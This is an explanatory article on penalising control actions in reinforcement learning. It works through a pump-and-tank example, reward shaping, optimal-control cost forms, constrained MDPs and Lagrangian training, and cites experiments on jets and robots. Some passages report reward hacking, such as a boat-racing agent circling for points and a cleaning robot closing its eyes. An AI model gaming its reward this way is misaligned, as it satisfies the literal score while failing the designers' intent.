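# Penalties on control actions in reinforcement learning, and how they stop a controller from meeting its objective uselessly

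## How a controller can earn full reward and still be useless

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. The engineer writes a score instead of a rule for running a pump, a heater or a robot's motor. A learning program then tries out actions, on the real device or in simulation, and shifts towards those that raise the score. A controller can earn the maximum score and still be useless, for example by running the pump day and night. A common remedy is to penalise the controller for using the actuator (the device it operates) by subtracting from the score whenever the pump is on. How well that works depends a good deal on why the useless behaviour scored so well.

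### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, reduces it to three signals that pass between a controller and its environment. At each time step, the controller observes a state, which is a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and observes a new state. Anything the controller cannot change at will counts as part of the environment. This includes the pump itself, like a robot's motors, so the action is only the signal that switches the pump.

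The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. For a tank with a pump, the water level is usually enough. If the reward also depended on whether the pump had been running a moment earlier, the state would have to include that fact.

A policy is the rule by which the controller chooses an action from what it observes. It can be deterministic (at level 1, always switch on) or it can give probabilities. Training changes the policy in the light of experience so as to raise the return, which is the reward added up over time. The adding up needs some care when a process has no natural end, because an endless stream of rewards sums to infinity for good and mediocre policies alike. One repair is to discount:

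G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If every step brings a reward of 1, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The other fix is to average the reward per step over a very long run. The average suits a device that operates continuously for months, and you can work it out on paper for a small example.

In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward shifts every policy's average reward by that constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise. A penalty can therefore change the ranking only if it applies to some choices and not others.

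### A tank with a pump

For example, a tank might have four water levels, 0 to 3. When the pump is on, the level rises by one each step, except at level 3, where the extra water overflows. When the pump is off, the level falls by one each step until the tank is empty. The owner wants water to be available at all times, so the controller earns 1 for each step that ends at level 1 or higher and 0 for each step that ends with the tank empty.

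Suppose the controller never switches the pump off. Starting from empty, the tank fills to level 3 and stays there, spilling water at every step from then on. Each step ends at level 1 or higher, so the average reward is 1. Now suppose the controller switches the pump on at level 1 and off at level 2. The level alternates between the two, the pump runs half the time and nothing spills, but the average reward is still 1. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so both policies are optimal. Their discounted returns are also equal, at 10 when γ is 0.9.

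The tie arises at levels 2 and 3, where on and off are both worth exactly 10. At level 0 or 1, switching off leaves the tank empty, and the best return still attainable drops from 10 to 9. Sutton and Barto explain that any policy that picks only among the actions tied for best is optimal. The tank has sixteen deterministic rules (on or off at each of four levels), and four of them are optimal, including always-on. Which of the four a training run settles on depends on incidental details, such as the starting values of a neural network or the way the code breaks ties.

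This changes if, in each step after the pump has acted, there is a one in ten chance that a leak drains two more levels, or whatever is left. The controller that works between levels 1 and 2 never has more than two levels in its tank, so every leak empties it and the average reward falls to 0.9. The always-on controller usually keeps its tank at level 3. A leak lowers the tank to level 1, and the controller loses a reward only if another leak follows on the next step, so its average reward is 0.989.

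| Policy | Pump running (no random leak) | Average reward, no random leak | Average reward, random leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% of steps | 1 | 0.989 |
| On at levels 0 to 2, off at 3 | 50% | 1 | 0.945 |
| On at levels 0 and 1, off at 2 and 3 | 50% | 1 | 0.900 |
| Always off | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Always-on beats every other policy here, including those not in the table. Suppose two identical tanks start at the same level and have the same leaks at the same moments, but one pump is always on and the other follows some other policy. The always-on tank is at least as full after every step, because running a pump never leaves a tank lower than resting it would, and identical leaks cannot make the fuller tank the emptier one. The always-on controller therefore earns at least as much at every step. It earns more in the long run if the other controller keeps switching off from time to time.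 Switching off at level 0 or 1 leaves the tank empty. Switching off at level 2 or 3 leaves it at 1 or 2, where a leak in that same step empties it while the always-on tank still holds water.

The always-on controller is strictly best only when a leak can empty a tank that a sensible controller keeps partly filled. If a leak took only one level, a controller that switched off only at level 3 would never let the tank run dry once it held some water, so it would earn the same reward as the always-on one.

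### Proxies, penalties and the names for gaming them

The reward counted only the steps with water in the tank, but the owner also wanted a dry cellar and a low electricity bill. The reward a learner trains on is called the proxy reward, and what the designer wants is the true objective. Always-on is a degenerate policy, meaning that it scores well on the proxy reward but is useless in practice.

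The literature has two terms for this kind of failure, and their meanings largely overlap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "reward hacking" as one of five practical research problems. It uses the term for cases where an easy solution formally maximises the objective as written but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent", such as a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, used the title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then.

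OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a controller trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

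The remedy at issue here works on the reward. A penalty is a negative term that applies when a named action or result occurs, and the penalty weight is the number that multiplies it:

new reward = old reward − w × (1 if the pump is on, 0 if it is off)

When w is zero, the controller faces the old problem, and as w grows, pump use counts for more relative to the water. Reward shaping is the wider practice of adding terms to a reward to guide learning. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as giving some reward on the way to solving a task instead of only at the end. A penalty for running the pump is shaping if it is there only to steer the learner away from a bad habit, but if electricity costs money, the penalty is part of the true objective. The code is the same in both cases, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they argue about such terms.

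Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. A penalty on pump use looks suspect by that standard. Yet a few pages earlier in the same chapter, they suggest a small negative reward for jerky motion in a robot arm that picks up and places objects. The two passages are consistent if smooth motion is one of the goals for the arm, which will vary from one installation to the next.

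### Merging and reversing

We can partly determine mathematically how far a proxy reward may depart from the true objective before it does harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy A earns more than some policy B under the proxy but less under the true reward. By this definition, a proxy can give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward and still be safe, as long as it never reverses the order of any two policies.

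Without the random leak, the tank example illustrates both cases. Let the true objective be the old reward minus a penalty c for each step in which water spills.

- With c at 0.2, always-on is truly worth 0.8 per step and the policy that works between levels 1 and 2 is worth 1. The proxy gives 1 to both, which is a merger. Among deterministic policies it reverses nothing, since the next best, a pump that alternates between levels 0 and 1, earns 0.5 on both counts.
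- With c at 0.8, always-on is truly worth only 0.2. The owner would rather have a tank that stands empty half the time, at 0.5, and the proxy still scores the flood twice as high. A training run could move from the half-empty tank to the flood with its measured reward rising all the way.

Mergers are fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy avoids every reversal only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards rates all policies alike. A reversal occurs even in the mild case, with c at 0.2. If the policy that works between levels 1 and 2 fails, one time in ten, to switch the pump on at level 1, the tank is empty after 5 percent of steps and never spills, so the policy earns 0.95 on both counts. The proxy ranks this policy below always-on, although the owner would rank it well above.

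This standard is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful swap exists anywhere among the policies, even though a given training run may never make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. The theorem is best taken as a reason to check a pump controller for reversals, since it does not predict that one will occur.

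### Three reasons for a degenerate policy

An engineer who finds the pump running all day could be looking at any of three faults, and each calls for a different remedy.

A degenerate policy can earn the same reward as a sensible one, as in the tank without the random leak. Amodei and colleagues trace many harmful side effects to objectives that cover one aspect of the environment and so implicitly give no weight to the others. More training will not help, because the learner has already found an optimal policy. The remedy is to break the tie, and even a very small penalty for running the pump will do that.

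**The reward favours the degenerate policy.** This happens with the tank that leaks at random and the boat in the lagoon. A tie-breaker is too weak here because the correction has to outweigh a real advantage. Even a small advantage can do damage. If the leak came once in a thousand steps instead of once in ten, keeping the pump always on would earn only about 0.0005 more per step than switching it off only at level 3, but a perfect learner would still choose it and flood the cellar. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about side effects generally, that a controller may cause major disruption for a very slight gain in its task. The engineer has to change the reward, or the limits within which the controller pursues it. It is also possible that the engineer is wrong and the controller is right. If an empty tank means a ruined boiler, the owner should perhaps want a pump that never stops.

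**Training stopped short of the optimum.** The best policy under the reward is sensible, but the learner never reached it. Suppose the tank's reward does include a penalty for spilled water. Early on, the learner finds that switching on earns more reward at levels 0 and 1. Its neural network generalizes this to levels 2 and 3, and it then tries "off" at those levels too seldom to discover the mistake. The remedy is better training, through more exploration, more time, another algorithm, or shaping terms that make the good policy easier to find. A heavier penalty would distort a reward that was already right, even if it appeared to work.

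The third fault is common because theory guarantees much less about training than about optimal policies. A finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy, which can be found by solving a system of equations with one equation for each state, so four for the tank. Solving them requires exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computing power, and states that leave out nothing relevant. Sutton and Barto observe that solving the equations for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Learners therefore approximate, and they rarely learn an optimal policy. Sutton and Barto write that "in practice this rarely happens".

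Later measurements support them. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) compared the best experience that learners generated during training with the performance of their final policies. Across several environments and algorithms, the best experience was two to three times better. The learners had found good behaviour but failed to keep it. Luck may account for some of this gap, since the best of many attempts will beat the average for any policy whose results vary, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a two- to threefold difference.

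Comparing the returns of the learned policy and a simple handwritten rule (on at level 1, off at level 2) under the training reward often shows which of the three faults is present. If the handwritten rule earns more, training stopped short. If the two earn the same, the reward does not distinguish between them. If the handwritten rule earns less, the reward favours the behaviour nobody wanted. OpenAI's comparison of the boat with human players is in effect this test, and the boat's 20 percent margin clearly indicates a faulty reward. The test requires a sensible rule to compare with, which is trivial to write for a tank but may be the whole difficulty for a machine that no one knows how to run well. Near-ties also take long runs to resolve when leaks or other accidents make the returns noisy.

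Weak training can also hide a fault in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. A pump controller may behave well for years only because its training was too weak to find that it could earn its reward by causing a flood.

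Engineers and theorists take four main views. Some consider actuator use itself undesirable, so they would include a penalty for each action in the reward. Critics of this approach reply that designers usually have a limit in mind, such as a maximum number of hours of pumping a day, and should state it as a constraint on the policy. A more cautious group would add only reward terms that provably leave the best policy unchanged, so that guidance during training cannot corrupt the objective. Others don't see the action as the problem and would penalize the unwanted result instead. For the tank, that result is the spilled water. For a controller whose jets steady the flow past a cylinder, it is the sideways force that constant blowing produces.

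## The case for putting a price on control actions

Engineers who put a price on control actions would say that the tank's reward was incomplete. Running a pump uses electricity and wears out the motor, and the owner pays for both. A controller that always runs the pump maximizes the reward it was given, but that reward leaves out these costs. On this view, the penalty is part of the true objective. Nobody has to write a rule for when to turn the pump off, because once the reward includes a penalty for running it, turning it off at the right moments raises the reward.

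### Effort in the objective

Optimal control is the branch of engineering mathematics that works out a controller from a model of the machine and a cost to minimise. It has charged for effort since at least the early 1960s, when the linear-quadratic regulator became a standard design. "Linear" means that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. "Quadratic" means that the costs are squares. At each step the controller pays for its distance from the desired state and for the size of its action, and it minimises the total over all future steps:

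J = Σ [ q × (error)² + p × (action)² ]

To see the effect of the weight p, suppose the water level is off by x, the controller can add any amount u in one step (negative amounts drain the tank), and q is 1. The least possible cost from an error x then has the form Kx². Splitting this cost into the current step and all later steps, then choosing the u that minimizes it, gives K² = K + p and a correction of x/K. If p is 0, K is 1 and the controller removes the whole error at once. With p at 2 it removes half of the remaining error at each step, with p at 6 a third, and with p at 12 a quarter. A larger p makes the controller correct more slowly, but for any finite p it still removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error at each step.

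Engel and Babuška (2014), in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, point out that the main justification for the quadratic cost in the linear quadratic regulator is that it lets linear systems be solved exactly by analysis. Reinforcement learning finds its solutions numerically, so this justification doesn't apply. An engineer can therefore penalize control effort, as the regulator does, but choose a different formula for the penalty.

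### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis also gives a philosophical argument for pricing control actions. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Richard Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017. If the hypothesis is right, the owner's wishes for water and for a low bill must fit into one number, with the penalty weight as the rate of exchange between them.

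In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further and proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including knowledge, learning and perception. This suggests that a capable learner with both water and electricity in its reward would work out for itself how to save electricity, for example by leaving the pump off while the tank is full. The proposal doesn't help us choose the weight on electricity, though, and a learner whose reward omits electricity has no reason to save it, however capable it is.

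*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They include the usual axioms of expected-utility theory, of which continuity matters most for pumps. Continuity implies that if the owner prefers a low bill to a high one, and a high bill to a flooded cellar, then the owner would accept some small enough chance of a flood to get the low bill. If the owner would refuse that gamble however small the chance, no finite price can represent the owner's goal.

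Others object to using a single number as the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, argues for rewards with several components that stay separate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions the field has made without much examination. These are serious objections to a theory of all goals, but to set a penalty for running a pump, the owner only needs to say roughly how much electricity an hour of water is worth. Most owners probably could. Keeping separate scores for water and power would mainly postpone that choice, since somebody has to settle the trade-off before the pump can run.

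### Pricing the tank

If the tank has no random leak and each step with the pump on incurs an on-time penalty λ, a controller that always pumps averages a reward of 1 − λ per step. A controller that alternates between levels 1 and 2 pumps half the time and averages 1 − λ/2, while one that never pumps earns 0. Pumping half the time is therefore best for any λ between 0 and 2, and leaving the pump off permanently is best for any λ above 2.

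A step of pumping is not worth a penalty above 2, because it earns at most two rewards. It raises the level by one, the tank takes one more step to lose that level again, and both steps end with water in the tank.

This result is encouraging for the pricing view because the designer has a wide margin for error in choosing λ. A λ of 0.01 leads to the same pumping as a λ of 1.9. The response to the price is also very different from the regulator's. Pump use stays at one half over the whole range and then drops straight to zero, and no price makes pumping a third of the time strictly best.

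Discounting changes the largest λ at which pumping is worthwhile and makes it depend on how full the tank is. When γ is 0.9, a controller with an empty tank incurs the penalty for two steps of pumping before it can first coast, and the rewards that offset those penalties come later and count for less. Starting from empty is worthwhile only if λ is below about 1.74, whereas topping up a tank at level 1 remains worthwhile up to 1.9. With λ at 1.8, the best policy keeps topping up a partly filled tank indefinitely but never starts filling an empty one.

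The randomly leaking tank is a harder test, because keeping the pump always on earned more reward there. It averaged 0.989 per step, against 0.945 for the controller that switches off only at level 3. That controller has to make up for leaks, so it runs its pump about 60 percent of the time, and its penalty is 0.4λ per step lower than that of the always-on controller. This outweighs the 0.044 difference in reward once λ exceeds about 0.11. Switching off only at level 3 is then the best rule until λ reaches about 1.58, above which the best rule is never to run the pump. A tie-breaking penalty of 0.01 would be too small to stop the flooding.

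Spilling water still carries no penalty of its own. Penalizing pump use prevents the flood only because this tank cannot overflow unless the pump is running, and because the penalty is large enough to make leaving the pump off worthwhile.

A second penalty can undo the effect of the first. Frequent starts wear out motors, so an engineer might add a penalty μ each time the pump turns on. The controller can halve its starts by pumping for two steps, from level 1 to level 3, and then resting for two. Its average reward per step is then 1 − λ/2 − μ/4, compared with 1 − λ/2 − μ/2 if it alternates between pumping and resting at every step.

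| Policy, with λ = 0.2 | No start penalty | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| One step on, one off | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| Two steps on, two off | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Never on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At μ = 0.1 the start penalty makes the pump run in longer bursts, as the engineer hoped. At μ = 0.5 always-on is the best policy again. When the tank is full, the pump can rest for two steps before it must restart. This avoids 2λ in power penalties but adds a start penalty of μ, so stopping reduces the total reward whenever μ exceeds 2λ. This assumes λ is below 1, since otherwise always-on yields no net reward. With a taller tank the pump could rest for longer, so stopping would still be worthwhile at a larger start penalty. If each start really does cost the owner that much, running the pump constantly may even be right, apart from its effect on the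 cellar.

In *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2023) used almost the same pair of penalties on a simulated industrial system. Three piston compressors fill an air tank while a valve opens and closes to imitate demand, and the pressure should stay between 3 and 5 bar. The reward for each simulated minute is minus the energy consumed, in kilojoules. Each time a compressor starts, the energy it would use in one minute at full power is also subtracted from the reward, which is 120 kilojoules for a 2,000-watt machine. If the pressure falls below 3 bar, a backup program runs all three compressors at maximum speed for one step, and the energy they use is subtracted from the learner's reward.

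This design is attractive because every term is in the same unit, so nobody has to decide how many kilojoules a bar of pressure is worth. In the tank example, the start charge would correspond to setting μ equal to λ, safely below 2λ. The comparison is loose because a compressor can also idle at its lowest speed, so staying on carries a smaller penalty than it does for a pump with a single setting. The start charge is also a convention, since Plisnier and colleagues do not derive it from measured wear. Their experiments concerned how to reuse old controllers on new machines and did not include a controller trained without the start charge.

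### How the form of the cost decides the form of the controller

So far the pump has had only two settings. Suppose it can now run at any speed, and half speed exactly balances the drain. The controller can hold the level by running the pump at full speed half the time or at half speed all the time. If the penalty is proportional to speed, both strategies incur an average of λ/2 per step. If it is proportional to the square of speed, the bursts still incur λ/2, but steady running incurs only λ/4. Only the squared penalty therefore favours small, continuous actions.

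Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out the general argument. Let s be the state and a the action, between −1 (full reverse) and +1 (full forward). The state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, and the controller maximises the total of r(s) − c(a) over time, where r rewards the state and c is the cost of the action. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a central theorem of optimal control, says that at each instant an optimal action must maximise the quantity

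H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

Here p measures how much the future total would rise if each state variable were slightly higher now. Only two terms of H contain the action, so the controller only has to maximise m × a − c(a), where m = p·g(s) is the value of pushing a little harder at this moment, and the best action for a given m depends on c.

| Cost of the action | Best action | Resulting controller |
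|---|---|---|
| None | +1 if m is positive, −1 if m is negative | Always at an extreme (bang-bang control) |
| w times the absolute size of a | +1 if m is above w, −1 if m is below −w, otherwise 0 | Full, off, or full in reverse |
| w times the square of a | m/(2w), cut off at −1 and +1 | Smooth, and small when m is small |

With no penalty, any benefit from pushing, however slight, justifies pushing as hard as possible. With an absolute-value penalty, every unit of effort adds the same amount w, so the controller does best by pushing either as hard as possible or not at all. With a squared penalty, the first bit of effort adds almost nothing and each further bit adds more, so the controller stops where the added penalty equals the added benefit. Seyde and colleagues derive the results for no penalty and the absolute-value penalty, and cite a textbook for the squared one, which follows from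 setting the slope m − 2wa to zero.

When m is exactly zero and there is no penalty on the action, the principle does not determine the action. This happened in the tank example without a penalty, where extra water at levels 2 and 3 had no value and the pump could be on or off. A penalty on the action's absolute value makes off the better choice there, and leaves the action undetermined only where the benefit of acting exactly equals the penalty. The derivation assumes continuous time, a known and deterministic system, and a state equation that is linear in the action. Seyde and colleagues expect similar results with random disturbances and short time steps.

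They also tested the prediction on a pendulum that a motor must swing upright. They computed the best policy numerically for each of the three costs, and each policy had the predicted form. The pattern also held for larger simulated robots. Walking and running controllers that could choose any intermediate force mostly learned to use the extremes when the task had no action cost. For the task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, which did have an action cost, the learned controller used extreme forces to swing the pole up and forces near zero to keep it upright. The squared-cost formula gives this behaviour, since pushing helps a great deal during the swing and very little once the pole is up.

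When Seyde and colleagues added penalties to walking tasks that had none, the results were more mixed. They penalized the square of the action and, in some runs, also the change from one action to the next. The movements became smaller and smoother, but the gaits withstood disturbances only slightly better, and the four-legged robot scored lower on the original reward. The penalties could also hamper exploration, which is a separate problem. If saving effort matters in practice, a controller should give up some speed to do it, so the lower score alone is not evidence against the penalties. The original reward did not count effort, so it cannot be used to judge whether the trade was worthwhile.

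### When a squared cost leaves an error behind

Copying the shape of the reward's goal term from the regulator can also cause trouble. Engel and Babuška trained a controller to raise a one-jointed robot arm from hanging straight down to horizontal. The reward was minus 5 times the squared angle error, minus 0.1 times the squared angular velocity. They set the weight on the motor voltage to zero, so they expected the arm to reach its target. Instead, the controller learned to move the arm quickly close to the target and keep it there, on average 0.14 radians (about 8 degrees) off.

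Much of this happens because the cost squares both the error and the speed. An error of 0.14 radians adds about 0.1 to the cost at each step, while a single step at 10 radians per second adds 10. That one step therefore adds as much as holding the error for a hundred steps, the length of a whole training trial. A policy that brakes early and stops short can score better than one that reaches the target. Discounting strengthens this effect because the error left at the end comes late and counts for less. The regulator's own cost has no discount and is summed forever, so a lasting error would eventually dominate it.

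Engel and Babuška then replaced the squares with absolute values, and the mean error over 50 experiments fell to 0.045 radians. Learning took about as long to settle, although the initial improvement was slower. Square roots, which penalise small errors still more heavily in relative terms, made learning unstable and left a mean error of 0.25 radians. So a penalty on actions did not cause the steady-state error in this study.

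They had a separate reason for not penalizing voltage. The motor has to push continuously to hold the arm horizontal against gravity, so if voltage is penalized, the controller can reduce the penalty by letting the arm sag. The same would happen with a variable-speed pump holding a level against a steady drain. The designer can avoid this by penalizing only the effort beyond what holding the target requires, but that amount has to be known in advance, and here the learner had no information about the weight of the load.

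### Experiments with priced jets and motors

Much of the numerical evidence on action penalties comes from fluid dynamics work from 2022 and 2023, so the learning algorithms are dated, but the trade-offs it measured are still informative. Sonoda, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag*, simulated turbulent flow through a channel whose walls can blow fluid out or suck it in at every grid point. The controller observed the velocity just above the wall and chose the strength of the jets. Its reward was minus the friction coefficient, minus a penalty of d/2 times the mean square of the jet velocity. They trained the policies in a channel barely large enough to sustain turbulence, then tested them in a larger one.

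| Weight d | Drag reduction, training channel | Drag reduction, larger channel | Form of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 27% | Abrupt switching between blowing and suction |
| 0.01 | 38% | 23% | Similar, but almost no action when fluctuations are small |
| 0.05 | 10% | 7% | Close to opposition control |
| 0.1 | 7% | 14% | Close to opposition control |

Opposition control is an older, hand-designed rule that blows or sucks in proportion to the vertical motion of the fluid above the wall, to cancel that motion. The change in form roughly matches the squared-penalty formula. When the penalty weight w is small, the ramp m/(2w) is so steep that the jets are nearly always at an extreme, and when w is larger the response becomes proportional.

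The weights in the table are substantial relative to the friction. The flow conditions that Sonoda and colleagues give imply a friction coefficient of about 0.0083 without control. Running the jets at full strength everywhere would incur a penalty of 0.005 at the lowest non-zero weight and 0.05 at the highest, which is six times the friction that the controller is trying to reduce. Given these penalties, it is unsurprising that the controller used its jets sparingly and achieved little.

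Sonoda and colleagues interpret the smaller drag reduction at heavier penalty weights as a sign that training properly accounted for the penalty. The results in the training channel fit this interpretation. In the larger channel, however, the policy trained with the heaviest weight reduced drag more than the one trained with the next heaviest, and with only one policy reported for each weight, we can't tell whether that difference is real or luck. Sonoda and colleagues also suggest that opposition control is close to optimal when control effort is heavily penalized. But the two learned policies that resemble it do so only in form, since opposition control reduced drag by 23 percent in the larger channel, much more than either of them.

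A light penalty on control actions can leave performance almost unchanged. Chatzimanolakis, Weber and Koumoutsakos (2023), in *Drag Reduction in Flows Past 2D and 3D Circular Cylinders*, trained controllers for eight jets on the surface of a cylinder moving through a fluid, with and without a penalty on the combined strength of the jets. They varied the maximum jet speed from 5 to 15 percent of the cylinder's speed and tested the controllers at five Reynolds numbers (a measure of how readily a flow becomes turbulent). With the strongest jets, the drag reduction was one or two percentage points smaller with the penalty at all five Reynolds numbers. At a Reynolds number of 4,000, drag fell by 33 percent without the penalty and 32 percent with it. Energy use at that Reynolds number was about 25 percent lower with the penalty when the maximum jet speed was 10 or 15 percent of the cylinder's speed.

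The saving came largely from jets that had been doing little to reduce drag. Without the penalty, one jet on the front half of the cylinder kept up a non-zero average output without contributing much to the drag reduction. With the penalty, its output oscillated around a small value. The trade-off was worse at the same Reynolds number when the maximum jet speed was 10 percent, with drag reduction falling from 23 to 19 percent. Chatzimanolakis and colleagues calculate "energy cost" from the same formula as the penalty, so the 25 percent saving is a fall in the penalised quantity and not a measurement of power.

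Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) provide more recent evidence in *NFQ2.0*, which returned to the task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a physical cart, using standard industrial motors and control hardware. Late in a long training run, when the controller could already balance the pole well, they added a penalty for every non-zero action. The penalty was 0.001 times the standard cost of one time step, and they hoped it would make the controller quieter and reduce wear.

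| Measure | Before the charge (episode 280) | With the charge (episode 341) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the pole is stable | 50.4 | 46.2 |
| Average deviation from upright | 0.60° | 0.54° |
| Largest deviation from upright | 1.92° | 2.28° |

The later controller visibly moved less and chose smaller actions, and its balance was about as good. Lange and colleagues attribute the slightly larger maximum deviation to those smaller actions. But they continued a single run and did not train a second controller for the same 61 episodes without the penalty, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement. The penalty is also the same for the weakest command as for the strongest. It rewards the controller for doing nothing, which may calm the motion indirectly, but it does not directly favor small actions over large ones, as a penalty on the size of the command would have.

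## The case for setting a limit instead of a price

A penalty for each step of pumping suits an owner who would always run the pump a little longer in return for enough extra water. Other owners have a fixed allowance, for example because their electricity contract covers only six hours of pumping a day or their neighbours will tolerate the noise for only that long. These owners can specify that the pump should run at most 25 percent of the time, but they would have to guess which penalty per step leads to that result. Critics of penalties would give the learner the limit itself.

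### Constrained decision processes

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which most authors take from Eitan Altman's work of the 1990s. It adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a cost at each step, separate from the reward, and a limit d on that cost. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of the policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost. For the tank, J is the share of steps that end with water, J_C is the share of steps with the pump on, and d is 0.25. A policy that respects the limit is feasible. An infeasible policy doesn't count as a solution, however much reward it earns.

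With few states and actions, linear programming solves the problem exactly. The unknowns are the shares of time the controller spends taking each action in each state, which are eight numbers for the tank. Both the water and the pumping are weighted sums of these shares, and the tank must arrive at each level as often as it leaves. Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, this program has the same optimal value as its dual, the problem of finding the right prices. He also gave a program that computes optimal mixtures of deterministic policies. A constrained Markov decision process often needs such a mixture, whereas a finite one without constraints never does.

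### The tank with a limit

Without the random leak, one step of pumping yields at most two steps with water, so a 25 percent limit on pumping allows the tank to have water at most half the time. But each of the sixteen deterministic rules pumps for 0, 50 or 100 percent of steps in the long run, so the only ones within the limit end with the pump off for good and the tank empty.

A fixed price doesn't single out a policy that pumps 25 percent of the time. As before, the best policy pumps half the time if the price is between 0 and 2, and never pumps if it is above 2. At exactly 2, both policies earn zero, and so does any mix of the two that rarely switches between them, so pumping 25 percent of the time earns the same as pumping 10 or 40 percent.

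The owner can still get nearly everything the limit allows by running the half-time cycle on alternate days. If a step is one minute, the pump runs for 720 of the 2,880 minutes in two days, exactly 25 percent, and the tank holds water for 1,439 minutes. The state has to include the day as well as the water level, because under this schedule the pump runs when the tank is empty on Monday but not when it is empty on Tuesday.

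A controller that observes only the level can come close by acting at random. Suppose it leaves the pump off at level 2, fails to switch it on one time in 100 at level 1, and switches it on one time in 201 at level 0. The pump then runs for 25 percent of steps, and the tank holds water for 49.75 percent of them. The controller alternates between working and idle spells of about 200 steps each.

### Training with a multiplier

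Linear programming is out of reach when a neural network has to control a machine with a vast number of states. The common substitute is the Lagrangian method, which folds the limit into a single expression:

J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The learner chooses the policy to make this as large as possible, while a second process chooses λ, which may not be negative, to make it as small as possible. λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes the expression as low as you like, so only feasible policies can score well. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the standard training loop:

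1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost J_C.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + K × (J_C − d)).
3. Improve the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, then return to step 1.

The step size K sets how fast the multiplier λ moves. With K at zero, λ never changes and the loop is ordinary training with a fixed penalty. Otherwise, λ rises while the controller is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". The two camps therefore use mostly the same method, but disagree over whether the engineer should set the multiplier directly or set a limit and let training find the multiplier.

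In the tank example, suppose K is 0.4, λ starts at 0.05, and the learner finds the best policy in every round. The half-time cycle is 0.25 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.1 a round. After twenty rounds it reaches 2.05, and the best policy is to leave the pump off. That is 0.25 under the limit, so λ drops to 1.95 and the pump starts again. From then on the policy keeps switching between the two. Pumping averages 25 percent, but an engineer who stops the training and installs the latest policy gets a pump that runs either half the time or never.

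Real learners need many updates to change their behaviour, which makes the swings larger. Stooke and colleagues explain that the swings arise because the multiplier is a running sum of past violations, a form of correction engineers call integral control. The sum grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks as the cost falls back to the limit. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the controller no longer needs correcting, and it drives the cost well below the limit before it fades. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and Stooke and colleagues found this lag in the training curves of simulated robots.

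They replaced the update with a PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative), the standard recipe for industrial controllers:

λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × sum of past violations + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term shrinks as soon as the violation does, which damps the swings. The derivative term responds when the cost rises, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit.

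Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of tasks where simulated robots move towards goals among hazards. The plain method oscillated or overshot in most tasks. A faster integral term alone could remove the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns were lower. Adding the proportional term kept returns high over a wide range of settings.

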